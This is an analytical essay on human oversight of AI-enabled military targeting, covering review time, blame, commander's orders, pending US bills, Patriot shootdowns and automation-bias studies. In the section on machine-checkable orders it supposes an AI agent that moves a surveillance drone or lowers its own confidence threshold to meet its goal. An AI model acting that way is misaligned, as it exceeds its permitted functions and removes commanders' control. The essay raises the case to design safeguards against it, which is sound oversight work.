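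According to the investigation, the army used up its pre-war list of targets within days and then relied heavily on AI, including a system called the Gospel and a database called Lavender, to find more. So commanders had widened the authority to strike before the software supplied many of the targets. From November the army tightened its procedures and halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger in low-priority strikes, which suggests that commanders had chosen the original figure and could revise it.

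### What one officer can review

The approving officer in the hypothetical brigade has six minutes for each of the 120 cases in a 12-hour watch. Two hours of meals, briefings and radio calls would cut that to five.

The average understates the problem because difficult cases take much longer than ordinary ones. If one case in ten is difficult and takes 20 minutes, the 12 difficult cases take four hours, leaving about four and a half minutes for each of the rest. If a software update then doubles the volume to 480 a day, the simple average falls to three minutes. But 24 difficult cases would take eight hours of the watch, leaving 67 seconds for each of the other 216, about a quarter of the earlier time. The officer will probably start treating difficult cases as ordinary ones, because that is the only way to finish.

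The brigade commander could restore the six minutes by assigning two approvers to each watch, or four a day. They would all need training and access to legal advice. They would also have to tell each other what they approve, since two officers might each accept a tolerable risk to the same village without seeing the combined risk.

Another choice is to accept fewer recommendations, perhaps by capping their number or limiting the software to launchers and artillery. This may mean missing a real target, and a launcher that survives can kill people. A commander may still prefer that risk to a review that is mostly a formality.

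The commander could also raise the confidence score that a recommendation needs before it reaches the officer. This is easy and can quickly halve the queue, but whoever sets the new threshold is deciding which objects no human will look at. The score is also a poor filter for legal risk, because the software can give 97 per cent to a launcher parked beside a house full of people, or to a lorry it has misidentified as a launcher.

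If the commander does none of this, the officer gets less time, and the commander should answer for that. The five elements in S. 4656 do not mention time. Under the HALO Act, testing "may include" checks on whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation, so a programme office could omit these checks.

### The moral crumple zone

A named officer with 67 seconds per case may serve mainly as someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

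One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. News reports concentrated on the crew, though Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for a flight even when software does most of the flying. Elish writes that control had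 spread across people and machines, but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

The parallel with the watch officer is close. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) applies the idea to military teams and describes operators who had to decide too quickly, had the wrong information, or felt like a cog in a machine. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that the phrase "human-in-the-loop" can shift liability from AI suppliers to users.

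Blame does not always fall on the nearest person. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, patients and others sued the manufacturer, and the press reported a computer error. Elish suggests this was partly because investigators had traced the fault before the story became widely known. Research on automated vehicles is mixed. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarises one study in which people put more responsibility on manufacturers and government when a vehicle drove itself, and another in which they still held passengers responsible.

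One reply to the objection is to have somebody powerful accept the blame in advance. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) calls this "blank check" responsibility. It concerns hypothetical robots that choose their own goals and whose actions it might be unfair to blame on anyone. A person of high standing could agree to answer for whatever such a robot did, in exchange for the prestige of the office. Champagne and Tonkens admit that this resembles scapegoating but argue that informed consent makes it fair. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives", through which commanders would take responsibility beforehand for systems too fast to supervise.

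Both ideas move blame away from the most junior person, which is an improvement. But neither gives the watch officer more time, and a general could sign for everything without changing anything in the cell. Consent is also a weak basis for responsibility at lower ranks, because a captain ordered to take the night watch has not really agreed to a bargain.

A better reply is to hold responsible the people who had control. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) offers two tests of whether it is fair to blame someone: whether they could practically have acted differently, and whether they understood the situation well enough. An officer with six minutes, a second image and a commander who accepts refusals would usually pass both. If the officer had 67 seconds and orders to clear the queue, they would not, so the person who gave those orders would be responsible instead. This keeps a human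 accountable, which Elish also thinks reasonable, without assuming in advance that it should be whoever pressed the button.

An experiment gives some support to the first of those tests. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen displayed six possible actions, but for some participants a simulated AI had blocked some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency every action led to a crash. People who had only one action available felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. All participants could reject every action, but they did so in only about 2 per cent of decisions.

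The participants were not soldiers, nobody could get hurt, and the study measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. Refusing was also nearly useless in the experiment because it could not save the drone. For the watch officer, refusing is a real alternative because the munition can keep circling, unless the commander rebukes every officer who refuses.

### Shift changes, allied tools and absent commanders

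Responsibility is easiest to lose when it passes from one person to another. On Air France Flight 447, one pilot pushed the nose down while another pulled it up, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The captain, who was out of the cockpit when the trouble began, returned too late to correct it.

The brigade's cell changes watch twice a day. If the outgoing officer leaves 30 unreviewed recommendations that take six minutes each, the incoming officer starts three hours behind. A strike that has been approved but not launched is more dangerous, because the evidence behind the approval may be an hour old. The incoming officer should review it again before the operator attacks. If a munition is already on its five-minute flight, the officer who sent it should delay the handover and remain responsible until it hits or breaks off. A log entry with both officers'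 names and the time of the handover would settle most later arguments about who was responsible.

Allied tools make it harder to name who is responsible. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes an Australian commander who receives a recommendation from a partner country's model. The partner's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, spent 16 hours building the picture of the target. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for a legal adviser, and nobody has said whether they are "operating to their standard or ours". The article argues that a partner's standard belongs to the partner and that an Australian commander still answers to Australian law. It adds that Australia has not published a standard for this situation.

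It suggests some inexpensive fixes. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one before approving the strike. A second authority would have to approve any strike that exceeds a set threshold of expected civilian harm or that a partner's tool proposed. A 90-second window may not leave enough time for this second approval, in which case the right choice may be to let the target go. Australia cannot discipline another country's analysts, so whoever agrees to use a partner's tool should get its test results first and answer for that choice.

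A commander's absence can cause the same confusion within one country's forces, as happened in a case that was not about AI. On 2 September 2025 the US military attacked an alleged drug boat and then struck it again, killing survivors. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Hegseth said of the campaign's first strikes that "you want to own that responsibility" and that he would make the call himself. He watched the first strike live, left for other meetings, and learned the full sequence of events a "couple of hours later", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Says He Didn't Watch Strike That Hit Drug Boat Survivors* (2025). Admiral Frank Bradley ordered the second strike, and the White House said he had acted within his authority and the law.

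Hegseth backed the admiral, but a reporter in PBS News' *Trump and Hegseth distance themselves from follow-on strike on suspected drug boat* said he was also "pushing down responsibility". A senior person can delegate without watching every strike, as long as a record made beforehand shows which decisions pass to the deputy when that person leaves the room, including whether to strike again. In the brigade, a commander who will be asleep at 3 a.m. should name the officer who can approve a strike beside a clinic at that hour, or order that nobody can approve one.

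## Writing down the commander's intent and limits

A commander who is asleep during a strike can influence it only through orders given beforehand. U.S. Senate bill S. 4656 lists such orders first among its five elements, as "documented commander intent and mission parameters", but defines neither term. It also sets no expiry for the orders and does not require a signature, so one vague sentence on a briefing slide might satisfy it.

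Under the bill, the Pentagon's record of an application's missions and failure modes would also have to cover its intended environments and targets, known limitations and underlying assumptions. That record applies wherever anyone uses the application, while a commander's order covers what one unit may do with it for a day or a week. The order should not allow anything the record rules out.

Written intent also affects what counts as an accident. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes civilian harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If nobody recorded the intent before a strike, investigators have to rely on the commander's later account, which may be self-serving.

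### Why a lieutenant can fill the gaps

Marine Corps University calls commander's intent a "personal expression" of an operation's purpose and end state, meaning the situation the commander wants when the operation is over. The intent lets subordinates use their judgement when they have no orders. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* explains that the purpose continues to guide a force, though its tasks may change. British and NATO doctrine use intent in much the same way, as part of mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why but leave them to work out how.

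Suppose a commander orders a lieutenant to occupy a hill in order to watch a river crossing. The lieutenant finds that trees block the view and takes the next ridge instead, which violates the wording of the order but achieves what the commander wanted. The lieutenant can do this because the two have trained under the same doctrine and perhaps worked together for months. The lieutenant also knows, without being told, not to burn down a farm to improve the view.

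Software has only its instructions, its settings and what it learned in training. If a commander wants rocket launchers destroyed to protect a river crossing, a model trained on labelled pictures to recognise launchers contains no information about the crossing. The commander's reason will not affect the model's output unless somebody turns it into a rule.

Large language models narrow the gap because they have learned from a great deal of human writing and can often infer what an instruction is for. But a commander can't easily predict what a model will infer in an unusual case. A commander can ask a lieutenant to restate the plan in their own words. It is worth asking an AI agent to do the same, though its correct restatement is weaker evidence than a lieutenant's of what it will do hours later.

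### A one-page order for the brigade cell

The left-hand column below lists what a usable order contains. The right-hand column gives an example for the fictional brigade, whose software looks for launchers in woodland near a village.

| Item | Invented order |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop rocket fire on the river crossing until the last convoy is over. Driving launchers out of range is as good as destroying them. |
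| Permitted targets | Rocket launchers and the vehicles reloading them. The watch officer approves each one. |
| Forbidden targets | Buildings, medical vehicles, people away from a launcher, and anything on the no-strike list. |
| Area | The woodland marked on the attached map, except within 300 metres of any mapped building. |
| Start and expiry | 06:00 on 12 March to 06:00 on 13 March, with no automatic renewal. Each strike approval lapses after ten minutes. |
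| Acceptable civilian harm | None expected. If the officer expects any, the case goes to the brigade commander. |
| Required confirmation | Two independent sensors, one with an image less than five minutes old. The operator must also see the target live before the final dive. |
| Permitted functions and version | Version 4.2 may detect, rank and recommend. It may not move drones, change its confidence threshold or send targets to the munition. |
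| Lost contact | If the link fails before the final dive, the munition breaks off and flies to the disposal area. |
| Events that void this order | A ceasefire, a new software version, the loss of either sensor, or a confirmed misidentification. |
| Signature | Brigade commander, with name and time. Each watch officer signs on taking over. |

The order already limits what the officer may approve, but the list of forbidden targets helps the officer notice when software mislabels something. If the model tags an ambulance as a reload vehicle, it appears on screen as a permitted target, and the forbidden list reminds the officer to look for medical markings.

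For civilian harm, the order tells officers how to refer a decision to someone more senior. It does not set a limit above zero, because officers can start to treat the limit as an allowance, as Schmitt worried they would with Israel's daily limit in Gaza. A commander in a harder fight may need to accept some expected civilian harm, but should then tie the amount to the value of a particular target.

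The confirmation rule depends on the confirmation being independent. If two analysts label the same drone image, the officer has two opinions about one piece of evidence. For its first five years, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July, would similarly require a commander or operator to use a secondary source to verify any target of an autonomous or AI-enabled system.

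The version number matters because an update can change what the software recognises. The senior review that follows a major change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms does not cover software that only recommends targets, so the brigade's order ceases to apply whenever the version changes. This is inconvenient, but a watch officer cannot judge whether an update was minor.

### Two changes the order did not foresee

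Suppose that at 11:00 shelling drives 40 villagers into the woodland. The order doesn't mention this situation, but its rules still work fairly well. The software keeps recommending launchers, because a launcher looks the same whoever is sheltering nearby. However, the operator may see the villagers in the live view, and if the officer expects any civilian harm, the case goes to the brigade commander. But if the camera shows only leaves, nobody knows whether the area is empty, so the order should also have required a clear view of the ground around the target.

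A change of plan causes more trouble. Suppose that at 14:00 engineers find damage at the crossing and send the convoy to another bridge, far beyond the range of the launchers in the wood. The written limits still apply, and the software keeps ranking the same launchers. But an officer who rereads the purpose should notice that destroying them no longer protects the convoy. They are still lawful targets, but destroying one that day probably offers less military advantage and so justifies less civilian harm. A launcher near the second bridge is outside the permitted area, so the officer cannot approve a strike on it, even though the commander would surely want one.

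The officer should stop and ask for a new order. Recommendations arrive at ten an hour, so a 20-minute wait delays about three, which the brigade can probably accept. The commander can then redraw the area and add a change of route to the list of events that void the order.

### When the tank formation scatters

An order can also go out of date because the enemy moves. In Just Security's drone swarm case, the tanks had 20 minutes to scatter before the drones arrived. If they scattered, it is unclear whether the original approval would still cover single tanks.

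There is a reasonable argument that approval to attack a group of tanks still holds after they disperse. The operator chose those tanks, and they are the same tanks wherever they go. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "discrete group" of targets and does not require the group to stay together. Crews often disperse when they expect an attack, so the commander presumably foresaw this. An approval that lapsed whenever the enemy moved would be of little use.

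It is difficult to know whether the tanks the drones find are the ones they were sent to attack. A tank driving cross-country at 30 kilometres an hour can travel ten kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, four times the area after ten minutes. In an area that large, the drones may find tanks from another unit, wrecks, or friendly tanks of the same model. Drones that recognise their targets only by type are attacking a model of tank, which does not count as a specific target group.

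The operator's approval still covers a tank if sensors have followed it since the operator selected it. Someone must still check the surroundings again, because a tank that was in an open field may now be beside a house. If the sensors lost the tank, the approval no longer covers it, and an operator has to select it again. Drones that cannot reach an operator should break off the attack.

A swarm that keeps hunting without an operator is acting as an autonomous weapon, even if its documents classify it as something else. The directive prohibits combatant commanders from allowing such use without specific approval, unless one of its exemptions applies. If the brigade commander had written "any tank in this four-kilometre square until 14:30", the order would have described an autonomous weapon's mission from the start, and it would still have needed senior review despite its clear wording.

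Enemy tanks are military objectives even when they are hidden, so the attack could comply with the law of armed conflict and still exceed what the commander authorised. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target package would bear command responsibility if the swarm did violate that law.

One more line in the order would settle much of this: "Approval covers these six tanks while a sensor tracks them, and ends for any tank that is out of sight for more than 30 seconds." Some tanks would then escape, and they might kill people the next day. A commander facing an armoured attack may decide this risk is too great. The commander should then write a looser limit in advance and get whatever approval it needs, so that the drone operators do not have to guess.

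### The HALO Act's limits

The HALO Act, the other U.S. Senate bill, would require designers to build limits on time, area and targets into the weapon. The weapon could not widen those limits without explicit human authorisation. If it could not finish an attack within them, it would have to stop the engagement until both the operator and the commander had evaluated the problem and considered what to change.

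That is stricter than the directive, which lets a weapon continue once an operator gives it more input. Under the directive, an operator might reselect the scattered tanks on a screen within seconds. The HALO Act would also involve the designated commander, who may be several headquarters away, so the tanks would often be gone before the evaluation finished.

The bill does not limit the size of the area or the length of the period, so a commander could designate a whole province for a month and still comply. Like the directive, the bill excludes general classes and types from its definition of a specific target group, but its rule on lost communications is looser. That rule bars an uncrewed weapon from attacking targets, including "general classes or specific types", that an operator has not previously selected. A lawyer could argue that an operator satisfied the rule by selecting "all tanks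 of this model" before the link failed.

Another clause would require the designated commander's review before a weapon takes actions "contravening applicable law". Read literally, it suggests a commander could review an unlawful attack and let it proceed. The bill separately prohibits any use of AI that violates the law of armed conflict, so the wording is probably just careless, but Congress should fix it.

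### Orders that a computer can check

Some limits are exact enough for a computer to check. A group led by Don Brutzman at the US Naval Postgraduate School has worked on such limits for robot boats and submarines, which are often out of contact with their operators. According to the school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, the aim is to give commanders confidence that these systems "will do what they are told to do" and will not do what is forbidden.

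The group writes a mission as a series of goals. In one example, a robot submarine searches an area, takes an environmental sample, searches a second area, meets another vehicle and returns. Each goal can end in success, in failure, or because the robot is about to break a constraint, such as staying 1,000 metres away from any ship it detects. The order has to state what the robot does next in each case. The list contains no loops, so a person can test every route through it. Five goals with three outcomes each produce at most 243 routes. Twenty goals could produce about 3.5 billion, so checking every route by hand works only for short missions.

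Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, developed the method further with funding from the weapons maker Raytheon. They first write the order in an ontology, a formal vocabulary that people can understand and computers can read. Software then checks the order for logical contradictions, such as one line sending a boat into an area that another line forbids. Finally, they simulate the mission and revise the order until it works.

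In their hardest scenario, an enemy makes a hospital ship emit the electronic signals of a warship. In one version, a robot swarm reacts at once and attacks friendly or neutral shipping, which is a war crime. In the other, the constraints prevent an automatic counterattack, and a human has to confirm the identification first. The scenario shows why the order should require confirmation, but because the researchers wrote both versions, it is not evidence of how often a real system would avoid the trap.

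Brutzman and colleagues also propose qualifying robots in four stages, somewhat as navies qualify sailors. A robot would start with rescuing a sailor close to its commander and would reach lethal missions against a deceptive enemy only at the last stage. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision*, the group's journal article, says that simulation, testing and certification are necessary in addition to logic. The group added the constraint outcome after its sea trials with two small robot submarines, so the evidence for that outcome comes from simulation.

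A computer could check much of the brigade's order, including the area, the hours, the software version and the age of the image. It could also lock the munition when the order expires. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, gives similar examples: no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions. But no computer can confirm that a strike will harm no civilians unless it has reliable information about who is under the trees. An order can also be consistent even though its map shows the wrong wood.

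AI agents complicate this because they choose their own steps. Just Security describes "agentic warfare", a concept from the company Scale AI in which software would plan, test and execute multi-step actions, and finds it unclear where this fits in the Pentagon's definitions. Suppose the brigade gave an agent the purpose line and told it to find launchers faster. The agent might move a drone that was watching the village, or lower the confidence score that a recommendation needs. Both steps serve the stated purpose, and only the line on permitted functions rules them out. It is much safer if separate software enforces that line and the agent has no access to the settings.

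An agent could also save time by translating a commander's English into a machine-readable order, but a commander who approves only the English version will not see a mistake in the translation. The Naval Postgraduate School group therefore requires that an order's meaning stay the same from when a person approves it to when the robot executes it. A brigade could meet that requirement by having the commander approve the machine-readable version, in a form they can read.

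### The objection from mission command

Officers who believe in mission command may object that their training warns against orders with 11 headings, because detailed orders go out of date quickly and an army that waits for permission loses to one that does not. Dotterer, in *Commander's Intent*, made a related complaint about US Army exercises in the 1990s. Company commanders issued statements of intent so long that they were hard to tell from the plan, and their missions suffered. The Army manual he quoted called for a concise statement that people two levels down could understand, which for a brigade means its company commanders.

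He was right about intent, so the brigade's order states its purpose in two sentences. Limits on force are different, and armies that practise mission command already use many. A company commander who is free to choose a route still may not fire into a neighbouring unit's area without coordination, or shell a hospital. The brigade's order leaves the watch officer free to refuse a strike, wait, ask for another image or suggest blocking the road instead. Most of the order's detail restricts the software and the munition. A commander may trust a captain's judgement after months of working together, but test results justify trust in software only under conditions like those of the test.

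The objection is stronger when communications fail. Suppose jamming cuts a drone team off from headquarters, and its order expires while enemy vehicles are firing on nearby troops. A rigid expiry would force the team to either disobey or leave the troops undefended. The commander can provide for this in advance, for instance by letting a team that has lost contact with headquarters defend nearby troops for two more hours if an operator selects every target. A munition that loses contact with its operator would still have to break off its attack.

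Length is also a problem, because nobody with six minutes for each case will reread a 12-page order. Limits that a computer can enforce should go into the software, so that the officer has to remember only the few that need judgement.

### How bad orders look

A poor order is usually so general that it would fit any operation. An example is "Operators will employ the system with appropriate care and in accordance with applicable law." The law already binds the operators, and the sentence, though it sounds responsible, does not help anyone decide what to do about a launcher near a village. The directive uses similar language, which is reasonable in a policy for a whole department. In a brigade's order, such language replaces a decision the commander should have made.

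Orders without an expiry date are more dangerous because they may have been sound at first. An order for a week's offensive in March can still be on the system in June, when families have returned to the village and farm lorries use the forest tracks again. Automatic renewal has the same effect. A commander who renews an order should have to state what has changed since it was last issued, even if nothing has.

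Other orders contain limits that nobody can check. "High-confidence targets only" means little without a threshold, and "recent imagery" could be five minutes or two days old. Even a limit with a precise number can be impossible to check. The cell can't reliably apply "No strikes within 300 metres of civilians" because it has no map of where every civilian is at a given moment. It can apply "No strikes within 300 metres of a mapped building", but that limit misses anyone in the open, so the order needs another rule for them, such as checking the live view before the final dive.

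A brigade can check a draft order for vague wording by giving it and ten old cases to two officers who did not write it. If they disagree about which strikes the order allows, the commander should rewrite the disputed lines before the next watch begins.

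## Training people on how the system fails

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and three aircrew died. Patriot is an Army air-defence system whose software classifies what its radar detects. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. On 22 March the software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew fired in what they took to be self-defence. Later the software registered a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the interceptor launched at it hit a US Navy F-18.

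The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained the crews to trust the software.

### What the Patriot crews had learned

The second shootdown happened despite a new safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put launchers on standby so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. When radar interference created the false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F-18.

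This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns. An Army board recommended reprimanding the headquarters officer, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews in both cases had done what their training and their commanders had encouraged.

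That training consisted largely of what the Army's own board called "rote drills". Crews qualified by following set procedures correctly, which gave them little practice with ambiguous cases. The training was also narrow. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had atrophied. The Army had also reduced the training and experience of its crews after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley warned about this kind of reliance on automation in a 1992 paper, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

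Crews also lacked a sense of how rare real targets were. By the Defense Science Board's count, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. An instructor could truthfully tell a crew that the software was right about 99.99 per cent of aircraft, but the crew would still need to question its alarms, because nearly a third of them would be false.

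The shootdowns also have other explanations. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report wrote that US Central Command blamed the Tornado shootdown on a faulty transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft as friendly. The Defense Science Board found that this identification system performed very poorly throughout the war, and that Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars. *Machine Failing* (2024) includes the shootdowns among accidents it attributes partly to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. Better training would not have repaired a transponder, but the identification system had already failed in many exercises, so instructors could have taught crews to expect it to fail in war.

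After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and it still held that authority in 2017. The Army added more checks on decisions to engage, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the software's classifications. However, Hawley reported that courses were not much longer than before and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

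### When people follow the machine and when they ignore it

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong output, as the Patriot crews did, or to miss something because the software raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject correct output and can be just as deadly. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a civilian aircraft in 1988, but the crew rejected that output and shot the plane down.

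*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) describes the early benchmark, a 2022 survey experiment in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape. After each answer, most participants received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

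People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people more willing to defer to AI, and one-hour introductory courses could have this effect. But changing an answer is not always a mistake, and few participants were at the expert end, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering both quiz questions about AI correctly.

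In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For only the trials in which it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

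The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The AI was right about half the time, so this implies they rejected roughly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The figure probably overstates their distrust, because the study counted advice as followed only if someone changed their answer, and many participants had probably already given the right one.

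Experiments with more realistic targeting tasks have found less evidence of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a close replica of a real military targeting system. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if they expected high civilian harm. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias, but that a single study should be interpreted with caution.

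The result is also limited evidence about oversight because the study compared trust in software with trust in human analysts. An officer could trust software less than a colleague and still approve too many bad recommendations from both.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes an Australian experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. They showed each of 81 trainee officers 12 short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and the trainees decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those an AI would add, which could be right or wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and the trainees could usually see whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera. With only 81 participants,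 the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found almost the opposite. In their first experiment, 135 participants, who were not chosen for military experience, saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and reversed their decision about whether to kill 61.9 per cent of the time. Their identification accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in these cases, little better than chance.

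The findings may conflict largely because some participants had evidence of their own and others did not. Holbrook's participants could not look at the marking again, and those who gave way had been less confident to begin with. The Australian trainees could watch the stranger's hands. A civilian study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), points the same way. It examined 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI answered 76 wrongly. Seeing the AI's answers helped people when it was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. However, these experiments also differed in their participants, stakes and warnings, so the explanation is still a guess.

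Some of the influence may have little to do with machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then made a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. After hearing the adviser's recommendation, 20 of the 41 with a robot changed their judgement, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The choice had no right answer, so the changes were not errors, but a watch officer might defer to a confident analyst as readily as to a machine.

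### Whether training reduces the bias

None of these experiments randomly assigned some soldiers to a course on failure modes and then compared how well they and untrained soldiers caught bad targets. The West Point result is encouraging, but the cadets differed from the public in many ways besides their training. For instance, they were more accurate in practice rounds and took the test three years later. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. In their data, general knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

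Cadets did respond to information about testing. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The public responded almost the same way in both cases. This suggests that officers can use a specific fact about a system's record, and such a fact may help them more than a lecture on how neural networks work.

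Civilian research offers some support for two methods. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a review of that research, reports that people and AI work better together after training on each other's strengths and weaknesses. It also finds that making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's can reduce over-reliance, but that confidence scores and explanations do not reliably help. Rheault's *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) says that nobody has established how familiar intelligence analysts must be with language models to oversee them meaningfully. In one small study it cites, ten expert reviewers judged deceptive cyber-threat reports to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones.

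An army could find out more about how well this training works at little cost. It could randomly assign half of a group of officers to train in March and the other half in April, and give everyone the same test between the two courses.

### A syllabus of failures

The Patriot crews needed to know that radar interference could look like a missile, and general advice to "remain alert" would not have helped them. A course should therefore start with the faults testers have found in the particular system and add those the unit finds in use. The table shows how five common failure modes might appear in the invented brigade.

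| Failure mode | In the targeting software | In the munition | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | It recommends a launcher from a three-hour-old image | It flies to a place the launcher has left | Find the time of each image, including one in a file that was updated a minute ago |
| Spoofing, or deliberate deception | It labels a wooden decoy as a launcher | False satellite signals shift its position | Check against a sensor that the same trick would not fool |
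| Unfamiliar surroundings | It mistakes snow-covered lorries for launchers | Its camera loses the target in smoke | Compare today's conditions with those in the test record |
| Overconfident scores | It gives a farm lorry 97 per cent | It reports a firm lock after two vehicles cross paths | Judge the image before seeing the score |
| Changed behaviour after an update | It starts labelling fuel lorries as reload vehicles | It picks a different vehicle in a group | Run 50 old cases through both versions and explain the differences |

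Training should mix faulty recommendations in with good ones, without warning. Real errors may be too rare to teach people much, and a good system can make people less careful. An officer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row may only glance at the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

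Instructors can plant errors in recorded cases, as long as they know the correct answer. They should do this on a separate training system. A false target in the live queue could be assigned a real munition, and an officer who suspects that a strange case is a test may take it less seriously. The planted cases must also vary. If every decoy in the course has the same shadow, officers will learn by rote to recognise that shadow.

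Every update calls for some retraining, because an officer who has learned how one version behaves may rely on something the new version no longer does. For a small change, a page on what testers found and an hour with old cases might be enough. If testers find a new failure mode, officers should practise with it before they approve strikes using that version.

### Operators, approving officers and senior commanders

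The munition's operator needs to know what the machine will do in each mode after each command. The Patriot order shows why, because the officer who said "ready" did not intend the effect it had on a system in automatic mode. An instructor could freeze the screen and ask the operator what will happen if nobody touches anything. The operator also needs drills in spotting a tracker that has jumped to another vehicle and in stopping the attack.

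The watch officer must be able to judge a file, but does not need to fly the munition. The officer must notice, for example, when two supporting reports come from the same drone image, or when a high score does not account for the house next door. Most of the planted errors should therefore be used to train approving officers and the analysts who prepare their files. Some exercises should include no software mistake, such as one where the software correctly identifies a launcher but there is a family beside it.

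Senior commanders rarely look at individual images, so testing how well they read them would waste time. They need to understand error rates, know the conditions in which the system was tested, and consider what the software never shows them. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes such omissions from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the brigade, software that ranks only launchers will never suggest blocking the road they use. An instructor could leave the best option off a list and see whether the commander asks for others.

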